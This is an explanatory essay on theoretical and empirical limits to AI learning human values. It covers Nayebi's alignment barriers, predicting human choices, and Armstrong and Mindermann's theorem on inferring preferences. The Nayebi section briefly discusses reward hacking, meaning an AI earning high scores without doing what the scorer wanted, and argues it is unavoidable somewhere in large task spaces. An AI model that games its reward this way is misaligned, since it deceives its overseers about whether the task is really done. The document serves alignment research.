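Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to measure the difficulty mathematically in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). The model has N agents, some of them people and some AI systems, who face M tasks. Each task has D possible states and an objective that scores every state from 0 to 1. Each agent has some private knowledge and its own initial beliefs about which state is the actual one. The agents send one another their estimates of the score and update their beliefs. They succeed when, on every task, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

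If the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, they will reach agreement after a number of messages of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The first term is the number of messages needed to arrive at shared starting beliefs, and the second is the number needed to reach agreement from there. For one person, one AI and one task, with ε and δ both 0.1 and constant factors ignored, the second term is 1.28 million messages. If thirty yes/no features describe the state, D is 2³⁰ and the first term is about 4.3 billion messages, doubling with each additional feature.

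This is an upper limit, so a cleverer procedure might need fewer messages. Nayebi also proves a lower limit. For some tasks and starting beliefs, no procedure can succeed with fewer than about MN² log(1/ε) bits. For two agents and an ε of 0.01, that is roughly 27 bits per objective, again ignoring constants. Ten objectives would need only about 270 bits. The total becomes impractical if there are as many objectives as states. Sixty yes/no features, for example, would mean 2⁶⁰ objectives and about 3 × 10¹⁹ bits. Nayebi calls this a "No-Free-Lunch" principle and concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable.

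The general lower limit does not grow with the number of states. Nayebi proves one that does for a narrower class of procedures, in which the agents first establish shared beliefs and no single bit can change the odds by more than a fixed factor. The limit is then of the order of

MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))

where ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. Large task spaces are therefore expensive mainly for agents who begin with very different beliefs.

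Agents with limited computing power do worse. They learn about one another by sampling, and if two of them differ only over an event with a one-in-a-million probability, they need about a million samples to notice. If they differ over even rarer events, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with D. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, earning a high score without doing what the scorer wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large task space. However, on a scale from 0 to 1, a one-in-a-million event changes the expected score by at most a millionth, so agents that need only roughly agree on the average could ignore it. The result matters when people care about rare disasters separately from the average, and Nayebi says the framework can represent that too. He also calculates that two limited agents with a single task could need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe,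 but that number comes from an upper limit on one procedure, so it does not show that so many steps are necessary.

The theorems address a narrower problem than "encoding human values" suggests. The unlimited agents already know every objective and disagree only about the facts, while the limited ones can score any state at any time. Uncertainty about what people value can be represented only as part of the unknown state. As a result, the general lower limit depends on the number of objectives, not their complexity, so "make people's lives go well" adds no more to it than "keep the room at 20 degrees".

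Nayebi describes making the problem easier by agreeing on a short list of objectives, concentrating on the parts of the task space where errors are dangerous, or designing exchanges that exploit the structure of the tasks. His summary for a general audience, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, gives the example of a coding assistant, which needs to write working, well-documented code but doesn't need to solve morality. For more general use, he proposes five goals in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. A short list reduces M, but an AI still has to learn what counts as deferring or as irreversible.

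### Whether the hard cases describe human values

The lower limit depends on the agents being unable to learn about one task from another. An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), builds the hard case from shifted copies of one small problem, with every state equally likely and no overlap between the copies. The tasks all have the same form, as tosses of a fair coin do, but agreeing on one doesn't help the agents agree on the next. The framework rules out such help because each task has its own states and beliefs, and the agents work through the tasks one at a time.

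Wolpert's theorem has the same feature, because when all tasks are weighted equally, the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. Nayebi's result is closer in logical form to the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, who proved that for every learner there is a task on which it does badly, but not that anyone will encounter that task. His result is stronger than theirs in one respect, since every procedure fails on the same hard case.

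Shared structure would greatly reduce the number of bits needed. Suppose verdicts on a million situations all depend on twenty underlying considerations, combined in a way that both agents know. The agents would need about 27 million bits if they treated each verdict as a separate objective, but only about 530 if they treated the twenty considerations as the objectives.

A commenter on Nayebi's summary said that if an AI could deduce human values almost entirely from its training text, people would need to supply only a short pointer to them. Nayebi replied that the lower limit on bits applies whenever the AI gets them, including during pretraining. The commenter agreed but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, which are much easier to obtain than bits from human supervisors. At 27 bits per objective, even if all the text were relevant, 10¹⁵ bits would cover a separate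 objective for every state only up to about 45 yes/no features. With more features, the text would not be enough unless the objectives shared structure.

Human values almost certainly follow some pattern. Sixty yes/no features can describe 2⁶⁰ different situations, and a person judges new situations with a brain of about 100 trillion connections, far too few to hold a separate objective for each one. The same parts of the brain must therefore handle many situations. Yudkowsky, who argues that human values are complex, illustrates this with a description of 1,000 bytes, which is far smaller than a list of 2⁶⁰ objectives. Differences between people add to the information needed to describe human values as a whole, but each person's values are subject to the same limit.

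A pattern small enough to fit in a brain could still be infeasible to find, just as a 128-bit encryption key is short but infeasible to guess. The best evidence against this is that children learn moral terms from a modest number of examples, a point Jackson, Pettit and Smith relied on. But children have inborn biases that an AI lacks, and an AI has to make up for them with far more text than any child reads.

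## How well human judgments and choices can be predicted

If people's judgments follow a pattern that a machine can learn, a model that has seen some of their answers should predict others. Researchers have tested this on gambles, opinion surveys, moral questions and the course of children's lives. The scores vary greatly, and a score means little by itself because people disagree with one another and sometimes change their own answers.

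### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the best score that any predictor could reach despite those disagreements. Suppose raters give yes/no judgments on a set of items, and any two raters agree on 70 per cent of them. Suppose also that every item is equally contested, so that the same share p of raters takes the majority side each time. Two raters agree when both are in the majority or both are in the minority, so

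p² + (1 − p)² = 0.7

and p is about 0.82. A model that knew the majority view on every item would therefore predict a single rater correctly only 82 per cent of the time. Its errors on the other 18 per cent would not mean that the judgments lacked a pattern.

The ceiling can also be lower at the same agreement rate. If raters are unanimous on 40 per cent of the items and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 70 per cent of the time. A predictor can match every judgment on the unanimous items but, on average, only half of the judgments on the others, so the ceiling is 70 per cent. Other mixtures with the same agreement rate give ceilings between 70 and 82 per cent.

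The ceiling also depends on what information the predictor has. Suppose 90 per cent of people in one country think an act is wrong and 90 per cent in another think it is fine. If half the raters come from each country, a model can predict their answers correctly 90 per cent of the time when it is given each rater's country, but only half the time when it isn't. Disagreement that looks like noise can therefore come from information the model lacks.

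*Controversial stimuli* (2019), a study of how people recognise images, gets its lower estimate of the ceiling by predicting each person's answers from everyone else's, and its upper estimate by finding the single set of answers that fits everyone best. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) finds that common estimates of the ceiling for recordings of brain activity are too low, partly because people's brains mix the same signals differently. If estimates for judgments are also too low, a model that seems to have reached the ceiling may still have room to improve.

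### Choices in experiments

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles, such as a guaranteed $10 or a 60 per cent chance of $20. They trained neural networks on about nine-tenths of the pairs and counted how often each network picked the more popular gamble in the remaining pairs.

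A network restricted to expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each payoff by its probability, correctly predicted choices between gambles 81.4 per cent of the time. A network restricted to prospect theory, in which people also distort the probabilities, reached 82.3 per cent, and an unrestricted network reached 84.8 per cent. The unrestricted network needed a lot of data, and a hand-built theory beat it on small datasets. A model that switched between two ways of valuing payoffs and two ways of weighing probabilities reached 84.2 per cent, so these choices seem to follow a fairly compact pattern.

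Part of the remaining 15 per cent is probably noise. If 52 per cent of all people prefer one gamble, most people in a random sample of 15 will prefer the other about 44 per cent of the time, and no theory could predict when. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of more than 2,400 two-player games, in which a neural network again beat the leading theories.

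Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many kinds of task with one model. They took Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, and trained a small set of added weights on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts each choice from the instructions and everything the participant has done so far. They tested it on new participants, and then on new experiments:

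| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none |

The percentages are geometric means of the probabilities each model assigned to the choices people made. Scores in different rows are not comparable because the tasks have different numbers of possible answers. The specialised model did badly on the task with three machines partly because its settings came from a task with two machines.

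Critics doubt that Centaur's results come from understanding each task. People often repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can use these habits to predict choices without understanding the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to these habits, and reports that Centaur does worse than specialised models on some tasks when it has no access to earlier choices.

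Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and replaced the instructions with one to always answer J. A model that followed this instruction would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the choices, it still beat them on two. Centaur predicted better with the original text, so its predictions depend at least partly on the task description. Habits are a real pattern in human behaviour, and predictions based on them can be correct, but they don't help predict a person's first choice in a new situation.

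In *Centaur*, an earlier version of the paper, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) estimated noise ceilings for two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between earlier and later rewards. The Centaur model scored well above the ceilings when it saw a participant's previous choices, which was possible because the ceilings were calculated as if each choice were independent of the others. When the model had to predict each choice separately, it only matched the specialised models, at about half the estimated ceiling. By that estimate, noise does not explain the shortfall, and some of the missing information was in the person's earlier choices.

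Predicting the next choice is also easier than producing a whole sequence. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often, and after 50 rounds the machines swap payout rates. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on most rounds, but if it plays alone it will never switch. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used this task with a simulated learner in place of a person. Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less after the swap, and in some runs not at all. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model beat Centaur at both predicting and playing.

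*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) is more favourable to Centaur, finding that theories drawn from its simulated choices can also hold for people. However, the task was similar to Centaur's training data, gave no feedback, and had no links between rounds. The paper recommends using human participants for tasks less similar to that data.

### Simulating particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also completed surveys twice, two weeks apart. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the paper) then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, on topics such as politics, religion and family.

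| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with the same material, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

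Studies of this kind often divide a model's accuracy by how often people repeat their own answers when retested, which turns 72.8 per cent into 92 per cent. On the same scale, predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75 per cent and requires no knowledge of the person. Using the interview and survey closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. Some of this gain came easily, because the interviews stated the answer outright for about one question in ten.

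The retest isn't a true ceiling either, because both of a person's answers contain noise, while a model's prediction need not. By the formula for raters, if someone repeats 79.5 per cent of their yes/no answers and all the answers are equally uncertain, a model could predict 88 per cent of them.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test with new questions. They used *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people who had each answered over 500 questions, and built a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model all of that person's answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that earlier twins made from these data had reached 71.7 per cent accuracy, about 88 per cent of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take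 part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as their willingness to share an article.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins averaged 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at 0.20 on average, compared with 0.15 for the model given only demographics.

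Noise can't explain a correlation as low as 0.20 unless people answer almost at random. If people's answers on two occasions correlate at r, a perfect prediction of the stable part correlates at √r with either set. For 0.20 to be the ceiling, the two sets of answers would have to correlate at only 0.04. Either the 500 answers lacked the relevant information, or the model failed to use it.

Park and colleagues got better results at the individual level, but they used a newer language model and asked about attitudes. Other survey answers may reflect attitudes more directly than they reflect reactions to a new experiment. The interviews are probably not the main reason for the better results, since survey answers alone worked just as well.

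Two other studies also found weak prediction of individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models' personality predictions often stayed close to the population average, which gives a low average error without capturing the individual. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) simulated office workers' reactions to new AI products. The overall spread of reactions was realistic, but the simulations did not reproduce the views of the particular people they were meant to represent.

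### Average opinion and individual opinion

Averages are easier to predict than individual answers because the noise in those answers largely cancels out. If 60 per cent of people agree with a statement, a model can predict that figure exactly and still be right about only 60 per cent of individuals.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. On opinion surveys, a purpose-built model that can run on a laptop had an error of about 6 per cent, as did Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. On new questions, Opus 5.5 was more accurate, with an error of 3.3 per cent compared with 4.7 per cent for the purpose-built model. These errors are small partly because groups within a country often have similar opinions. In another test, using the national figure for every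 group gave an error of 5.6 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for the purpose-built model.

Predictions of average answers are not always accurate. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the digital twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from averaging the answers of ten people chosen at random. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with simulated participants. The simulations predicted well which experiments would have large effects, but typically produced effects about five times too large.

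*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tests models on a Dutch survey panel, using answers from before 2023 to predict later ones. It recommends simulating respondents mainly for designing surveys and spotting questions that are likely to give stable overall results.

### Moral judgments and preferences between answers

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a system that judges short descriptions of everyday acts. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi rates ignoring a phone call from your boss as bad, but justifiable if you are in a meeting. It has trouble with illegal acts, and may rate running a red light as justifiable if you are in a hurry.

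The 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. If two people agreed on 82 per cent of cases, and every case was equally contested, 90 per cent would be the highest score possible. If they agreed on 99 per cent, the system could avoid many of its mistakes.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test the ethical competence of language models, and found that most check whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. A high score on such scenarios is weak evidence of how well a model would match people's judgments in the messier cases of everyday life. Centaur has been tested on less familiar material. Its training data did not include the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted those decisions well, while smaller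 models and models without the extra training did not predict consistently well across the new tasks.

AI companies also need to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. They train reward models to do this and use the predictions to train chatbots. When OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022, the raters who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices about 72 per cent of the time. At that rate of agreement, the ceiling on accuracy is between 73 and 84 per cent, so the model may have been close to the best possible for those raters. OpenAI also split these raters into five groups, trained five models, each on four of the groups, and tested each model on the group left out. Accuracy fell only slightly, to about 70 per cent, so most of what the models learned also applied to raters whose choices they had not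 seen.

### Life outcomes

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used records of American children from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that the best models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. For grades, the best score was 0.19, where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The typical error was therefore only about 10 per cent smaller than if the average had been predicted for every child.

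Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the average squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Y is a child's grade average, X is the child's record and f is the model. The variance term measures how much grade averages differ among children with identical records. It is called irreducible because no method can lower it without changing the data. The other term is learning error, which arises when the model has not learned the true mean of Y for each kind of record.

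The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the errors came from. One girl, Bella, struggled at school after her father died unexpectedly. His death came after the last survey the models could use. Another, Lola, got better grades than predicted. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning during a difficult period, but the survey didn't cover this. A third, Hennessey, had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest option available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted a grade average of 2.71 for her, and she reported 1.25.

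These are cases of missing information. A better survey could have recorded Lola's neighbour or Hennessey's fights, though no survey at age nine could have recorded a later death. The children's reactions were understandable. Anyone who knew about the death, for example, would have expected Bella's grades to suffer.

More questions would not necessarily help, however, because they can increase the learning error while reducing the irreducible error. The teams had 12,942 facts about each child but only 2,121 children to learn from. Even a model that used only 1,000 facts, plus every pair of them, would have to estimate 500,500 numbers.

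Prediction errors depended strongly on the family, so a poor choice of method is unlikely to be the main problem. But all the teams learned from the same few thousand children and could have made the same learning errors. The interviews reveal causes of error in particular cases, but not how much of the total error each cause explains.

### Choices that may lack a pattern

A person's behaviour can be stable but only weakly related to anything else a model knows about them. Economic games may be an example. Park and colleagues had participants make real-money choices, such as how much to share with a stranger. With the interview and surveys, the model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the sample average for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21, which suggests that much of the error was noise. But those two sets of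 choices had a correlation of 0.90, and no simulation did better than 0.57, which suggests that people were consistent and the model missed something.

Park and colleagues propose asking people directly how they weigh their own gains against other people's. If the answers improved predictions of generosity in these games, the problem would have been missing information. If no such question ever helped, there would be more reason to think that generosity in these games is truly irregular.

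Other choices may be random for a good reason. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) examines a game in which people choose between two options with uncertain rewards, either once or six times. Someone with six choices has a reason to try the option that looks worse, because what they learn may improve their later choices. In a sample of well over a thousand people, choices were more variable and harder to predict when people had six to make.

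If the brain makes some of these choices by something like a coin toss, more data about the person won't help predict them. The failure of existing models doesn't prove that the choices are random, since the output of a cipher also looks random to anyone without the key. Researchers can narrow down the explanations by giving someone exactly the same game twice. If the person chooses differently, something other than what they saw in the game affected the choice. That could be chance, but it could also be mood or memories of the first attempt.

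## Whether predicting behaviour reveals what people value

Predicting everything a person would do in every situation would not necessarily reveal what the person wants. People make mistakes, so very different wants can produce the same behaviour if the mistakes also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes, and argued that a preference for simple explanations does not help.

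Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a reward function from a person's behaviour. The reward function scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it. Most versions assume that people choose the best action, or come close to it with random errors. But people also make systematic errors, such as planning only a few steps ahead, forgetting things and holding false beliefs.

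### One smoker, five explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a planner–reward pair. The reward function R scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so watching for longer would add nothing.

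Take a woman called Nora, who can smoke or not smoke in two situations. She never smokes at work and always smokes at home. At least five pairs fit:

| Explanation | What Nora wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Not to smoke (+1 for not smoking, −1 for smoking) | Does what she wants at work and the opposite at home |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing (0 for everything) | Behaves this way whatever she wants |
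| Greedy planner | Exactly what she does (1 for not smoking at work and for smoking at home, 0 otherwise) | Always picks the highest score |
| Anti-greedy planner | Anything but what she does (−1 for not smoking at work and for smoking at home, 0 otherwise) | Always picks the lowest score |
| Weak will reversed | To smoke (+1 for smoking, −1 for not smoking) | Does the opposite of what she wants at work and what she wants at home |

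Most people would choose the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate, because they contain nothing beyond the policy. All five predict the same behaviour, but what a helpful machine should do depends on which one is correct. If the first is correct, it should hide the cigarettes at home. If the third is correct, it should leave her alone, and if the last is correct, it should hand her cigarettes at work.

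Any reward function R fits the behaviour in the same way, because the indifferent planner produces π whatever R is. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to another of Hume's arguments, that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. One is harmless, because doubling every score leaves the best choices unchanged. Two reward functions may also make the same actions best in one environment, but watching a perfectly rational person in enough other environments can tell them apart. Neither point helps with Nora, because her planner could differ from a rational one in every environment.

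### Half the maximal regret

This ambiguity can lead a machine to choose badly for Nora. Suppose it makes both of her choices, once each, and her score is the sum of the two rewards. Its regret is the best possible score minus the score she gets. The largest possible regret is 4, when she gets −1 twice and could have had +1 twice. If every reward function remains possible, any definite pair of choices risks this much regret, because R could give −1 to exactly those choices and +1 to the alternatives. Tossing a coin for each choice limits the expected regret to 2.

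No method can guarantee less than half the maximum. Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proved this in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to behaviour:

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

The maximum on the left is over reward functions, for the machine's own policy π, and the one on the right is over reward functions and all policies π′. To see why this holds, take the reward function with the largest gap between its best score B and its worst score W. A policy that scores v has a regret of B − v. If the true reward function is the negative of this one, every score changes sign, so the best score is −W, the policy scores −v, and its regret is v − W. The two regrets add up to B − W, so at least one of them is at least half of that.

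A machine that knows all of Nora's behaviour but assumes nothing about her planner therefore has no better worst-case guarantee than one that tosses coins. This result doesn't take into account that some reward functions are absurd. The obvious way to exclude those is to give them a low probability in advance.

### Why simplicity does not select the sensible pair

A simplicity prior gets around the theorems for learning and search, and more data can correct it. In the modulo 19 example, one more observation could rule out one of the two rules. But the five explanations of Nora's behaviour agree on every observation, so the choice among them depends entirely on the prior.

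Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity is a poor guide for choosing among the pairs of planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour. Suppose the shortest description of a person's policy is a million bits long. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits produces the policy, and describing that step takes perhaps 100 bits, so no such pair can have a description shorter than 999,900 bits. Someone who has the policy can also build a degenerate pair from it with a brief instruction, such as "ignore the reward and follow the policy" or "give 1 to whatever the policy does, then pick the highest score". If that instruction also takes 100 bits, each degenerate pair has a description of at most 1,000,100 bits, which is within 200 bits of the minimum.

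A sensible pair must also specify which of the person's actions are mistakes. If the pair's description is 10,000 bits longer than the policy's, the prior makes each degenerate pair at least 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as probable, and observing the person's behaviour cannot reverse this.

Reversing a pair adds even less complexity. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged, whatever the pair. A difference of a few bits has a small effect in a simplicity prior, but "pick the highest score" and "pick the lowest score" are about equally short instructions, so there is no reason to expect that effect to favour the true pair. By this measure, a person who loves her children and usually acts on it is hardly simpler than one who hates them and usually fails to act on it.

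Counting computing time as well as length does not remove the problem. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for each available action to find which one scores 1, so with ten actions it takes ten times as long. A standard measure adds only the logarithm of the running time, though, so the increase is 3.3 bits. The indifferent planner runs the policy just once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three degenerate pairs, but someone could then use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward function in whatever proportion is required.

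### Which steps are proved

Three of the results are exact: every reward function fits every policy, the three degenerate pairs fit, and the regret bound holds. The claims about simplicity are proved only for a description language in which the small operations have short descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language reasonable, but leave it to intuition how short the descriptions must be. Someone could design a language that favours the sensible pair, but only if they already knew that pair.

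The claim that a sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it partly with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include the strength of each such bias. But the policy already contains these effects, since they are part of what people do, so the conjecture holds only if a sensible pair also contains information that goes beyond behaviour.

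Their better evidence is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviours. People also disagreed about which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a judgement about what counts as a mistake depends on who makes it and when, it contains information that isn't in the behaviour. It is unclear how much information it adds, because people who disagree about gambles may still share a short rule that settles most cases.

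Much of the result would remain even if the conjecture were false. If a sensible pair were as short as the degenerate ones, it would only tie with them, so the prior would still not select it.

### Assumptions that could fill the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions to learn what people want, not that it can never do so. These are assumptions about people's wants or mistakes that the machine cannot deduce from behaviour. People must make some too, since the theorem also applies to them, yet they often agree about who is being irrational.

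The most common assumption in practice is that people make mistakes at random, and make worse mistakes less often. A standard version makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to the power of its value. An action worth 1 more than the only alternative then has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one worth 3 more has a 95 per cent chance. This assumption works well for occasional slips. It gives the wrong answer for Nora, because it implies that someone who smokes at home every night values doing so. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimated their strength along with the person's preferences. This works to the extent that they have included the right biases.

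Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They replaced the fixed planner with one that training could adjust to match the person's behaviour. This sometimes inferred rewards better than assuming the wrong planner did. But an adjustable planner had to be approximate, and the loss from giving up an exact one was much larger than the gain from learning the biases. They recommend a compromise between flexible learning and known facts about human biases. The theorem applies to their approach too, so it still needs information from outside the behaviour. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, the learner either assumes that the true planner is close to noisy rationality or learns the planner with supervision.

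Facts about the brain offer more evidence of what someone values, because the theorem assumes that the observer sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand, a pair of tens, would beat her, though Bob has been betting as if he had it. She calls his bet. She may want the money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above a half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, in which case she estimates her chance from his confidence and calls because it is below a half. Her action is the same in both cases, but the computation behind it differs.

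An observer can read a person's values from the computation in their brain only by knowing what its parts represent, and those parts are not labelled. The observer also needs another assumption to decide which part counts as what the person wants. Nora's brain presumably contains both a craving for cigarettes and a resolution to quit, and anatomy does not determine which she would endorse.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed judging a reward function both by how simple it is and by how hard it would be to match the person's score by luck. One can divide the function's simplicity weight, 2⁻ᴷ, by the chance that a randomly chosen program would score at least as highly as the person, with short programs likelier to be chosen than long ones. If Nora wants nothing, every program does as well as she does, so the result is about 1. If she wants exactly what she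 does, the chance is tiny, but the reward function is as long as the policy, so the two roughly cancel. A reward function that reverses her wants gets a low result because nearly any program satisfies it better than she does. A reward function of 10,000 bits that only one random program in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ would satisfy as well as she does gets 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, far more than any of the others.

This removes all the degenerate pairs, but it assumes that people are good at getting what they want. It may still treat a regular mistake as something the person wants. "Wants not to smoke, except at home" is only slightly longer than "wants not to smoke", and Nora satisfies the longer description much better.

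One could also listen to what people say. Nora may say that she wishes she hadn't smoked last night. A policy includes what a person says, so the theorem covers this remark too, and the greedy planner explains it by giving her a reward for making it. The remark is evidence about her wants only if we assume that people are usually honest and fairly accurate about themselves, at least when they are calm and well informed. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this is straightforward. The order of questions in a survey can change what people report about their own values, and people are partly blind to their own biases. These are good reasons not to treat any single remark as final, but they matter less for wants that people report consistently however the question is phrased, such as wanting their children to be safe. Of all these assumptions, trust in considered statements is probably the one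 most people already accept.

### What behaviour can identify when the planner is known

What someone wants remains ambiguous even when a learner knows how behaviour depends on wants. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what remains undetermined about a reward function given unlimited data of several kinds, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action. It also examines whether the remaining ambiguity affects the task the reward function is needed for.

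For example, suppose a man always picks coffee over tea and tea over water. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 fit these choices, and so do scores of 3, 1 and 0. A waiter who has to bring him one drink can use either set. But suppose the waiter can offer either tea or an even chance of coffee or water. The gamble is worth 1.5 under both sets, so the waiter should bring tea under the first set, where tea scores 2, and offer the gamble under the second, where tea scores 1. Seeing the man choose once between tea and the gamble would show which set is right, but seeing more choices between single drinks never would.

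A person's mistakes can even help a learner infer what they value, provided the learner knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who can head for either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the learner can't infer the preference from their behaviour. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer. A learner that wrongly believed this person was rational could draw the wrong conclusion from the same move. Researchers call this error misspecification, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it together with the ambiguity that arises when different preferences lead to the same behaviour.

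### Barnett's argument about language models

Language models learn from much more than behaviour alone, because their training text contains many statements about what people want, what they regret and which of their actions were foolish. A model that learns to predict such statements picks up people's normative assumptions as facts about how people talk. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not prevent it from judging Nora as most people would.

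Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, based an argument on this ability in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He distinguishes between an AI that understands human values, a function that people can consult about how good an outcome is, and an AI that cares about the answer. Researchers at MIRI, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had described the second as hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the following year, he said the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room was a fairly realistic picture of AI.

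GPT-4, then a new OpenAI model, usually did what people meant, unlike the broom, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett concluded that asking such a model whether an outcome is good would soon work about as well as asking an average person, so specifying values was easier than MIRI had suggested. He took the complexity of value to mean that an AI must learn values instead of having programmers write them down, and thought it revealed little about how hard alignment is.

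MIRI's researchers replied that Barnett had misread them. They had always expected a capable AI to understand people, and thought the hard part was making it care. Barnett said he agreed with them about making it care, but his point was about the function people can consult. A year later, he stood by the argument but regretted his wording, which had led many readers to think he was accusing MIRI of predicting that AI would not understand values.

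Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "human values". If the phrase means what people say they value when asked, GPT-4 could already report a good deal of it. If it means what people would want after much more knowledge and reflection, nobody has the answers needed to check a model's.

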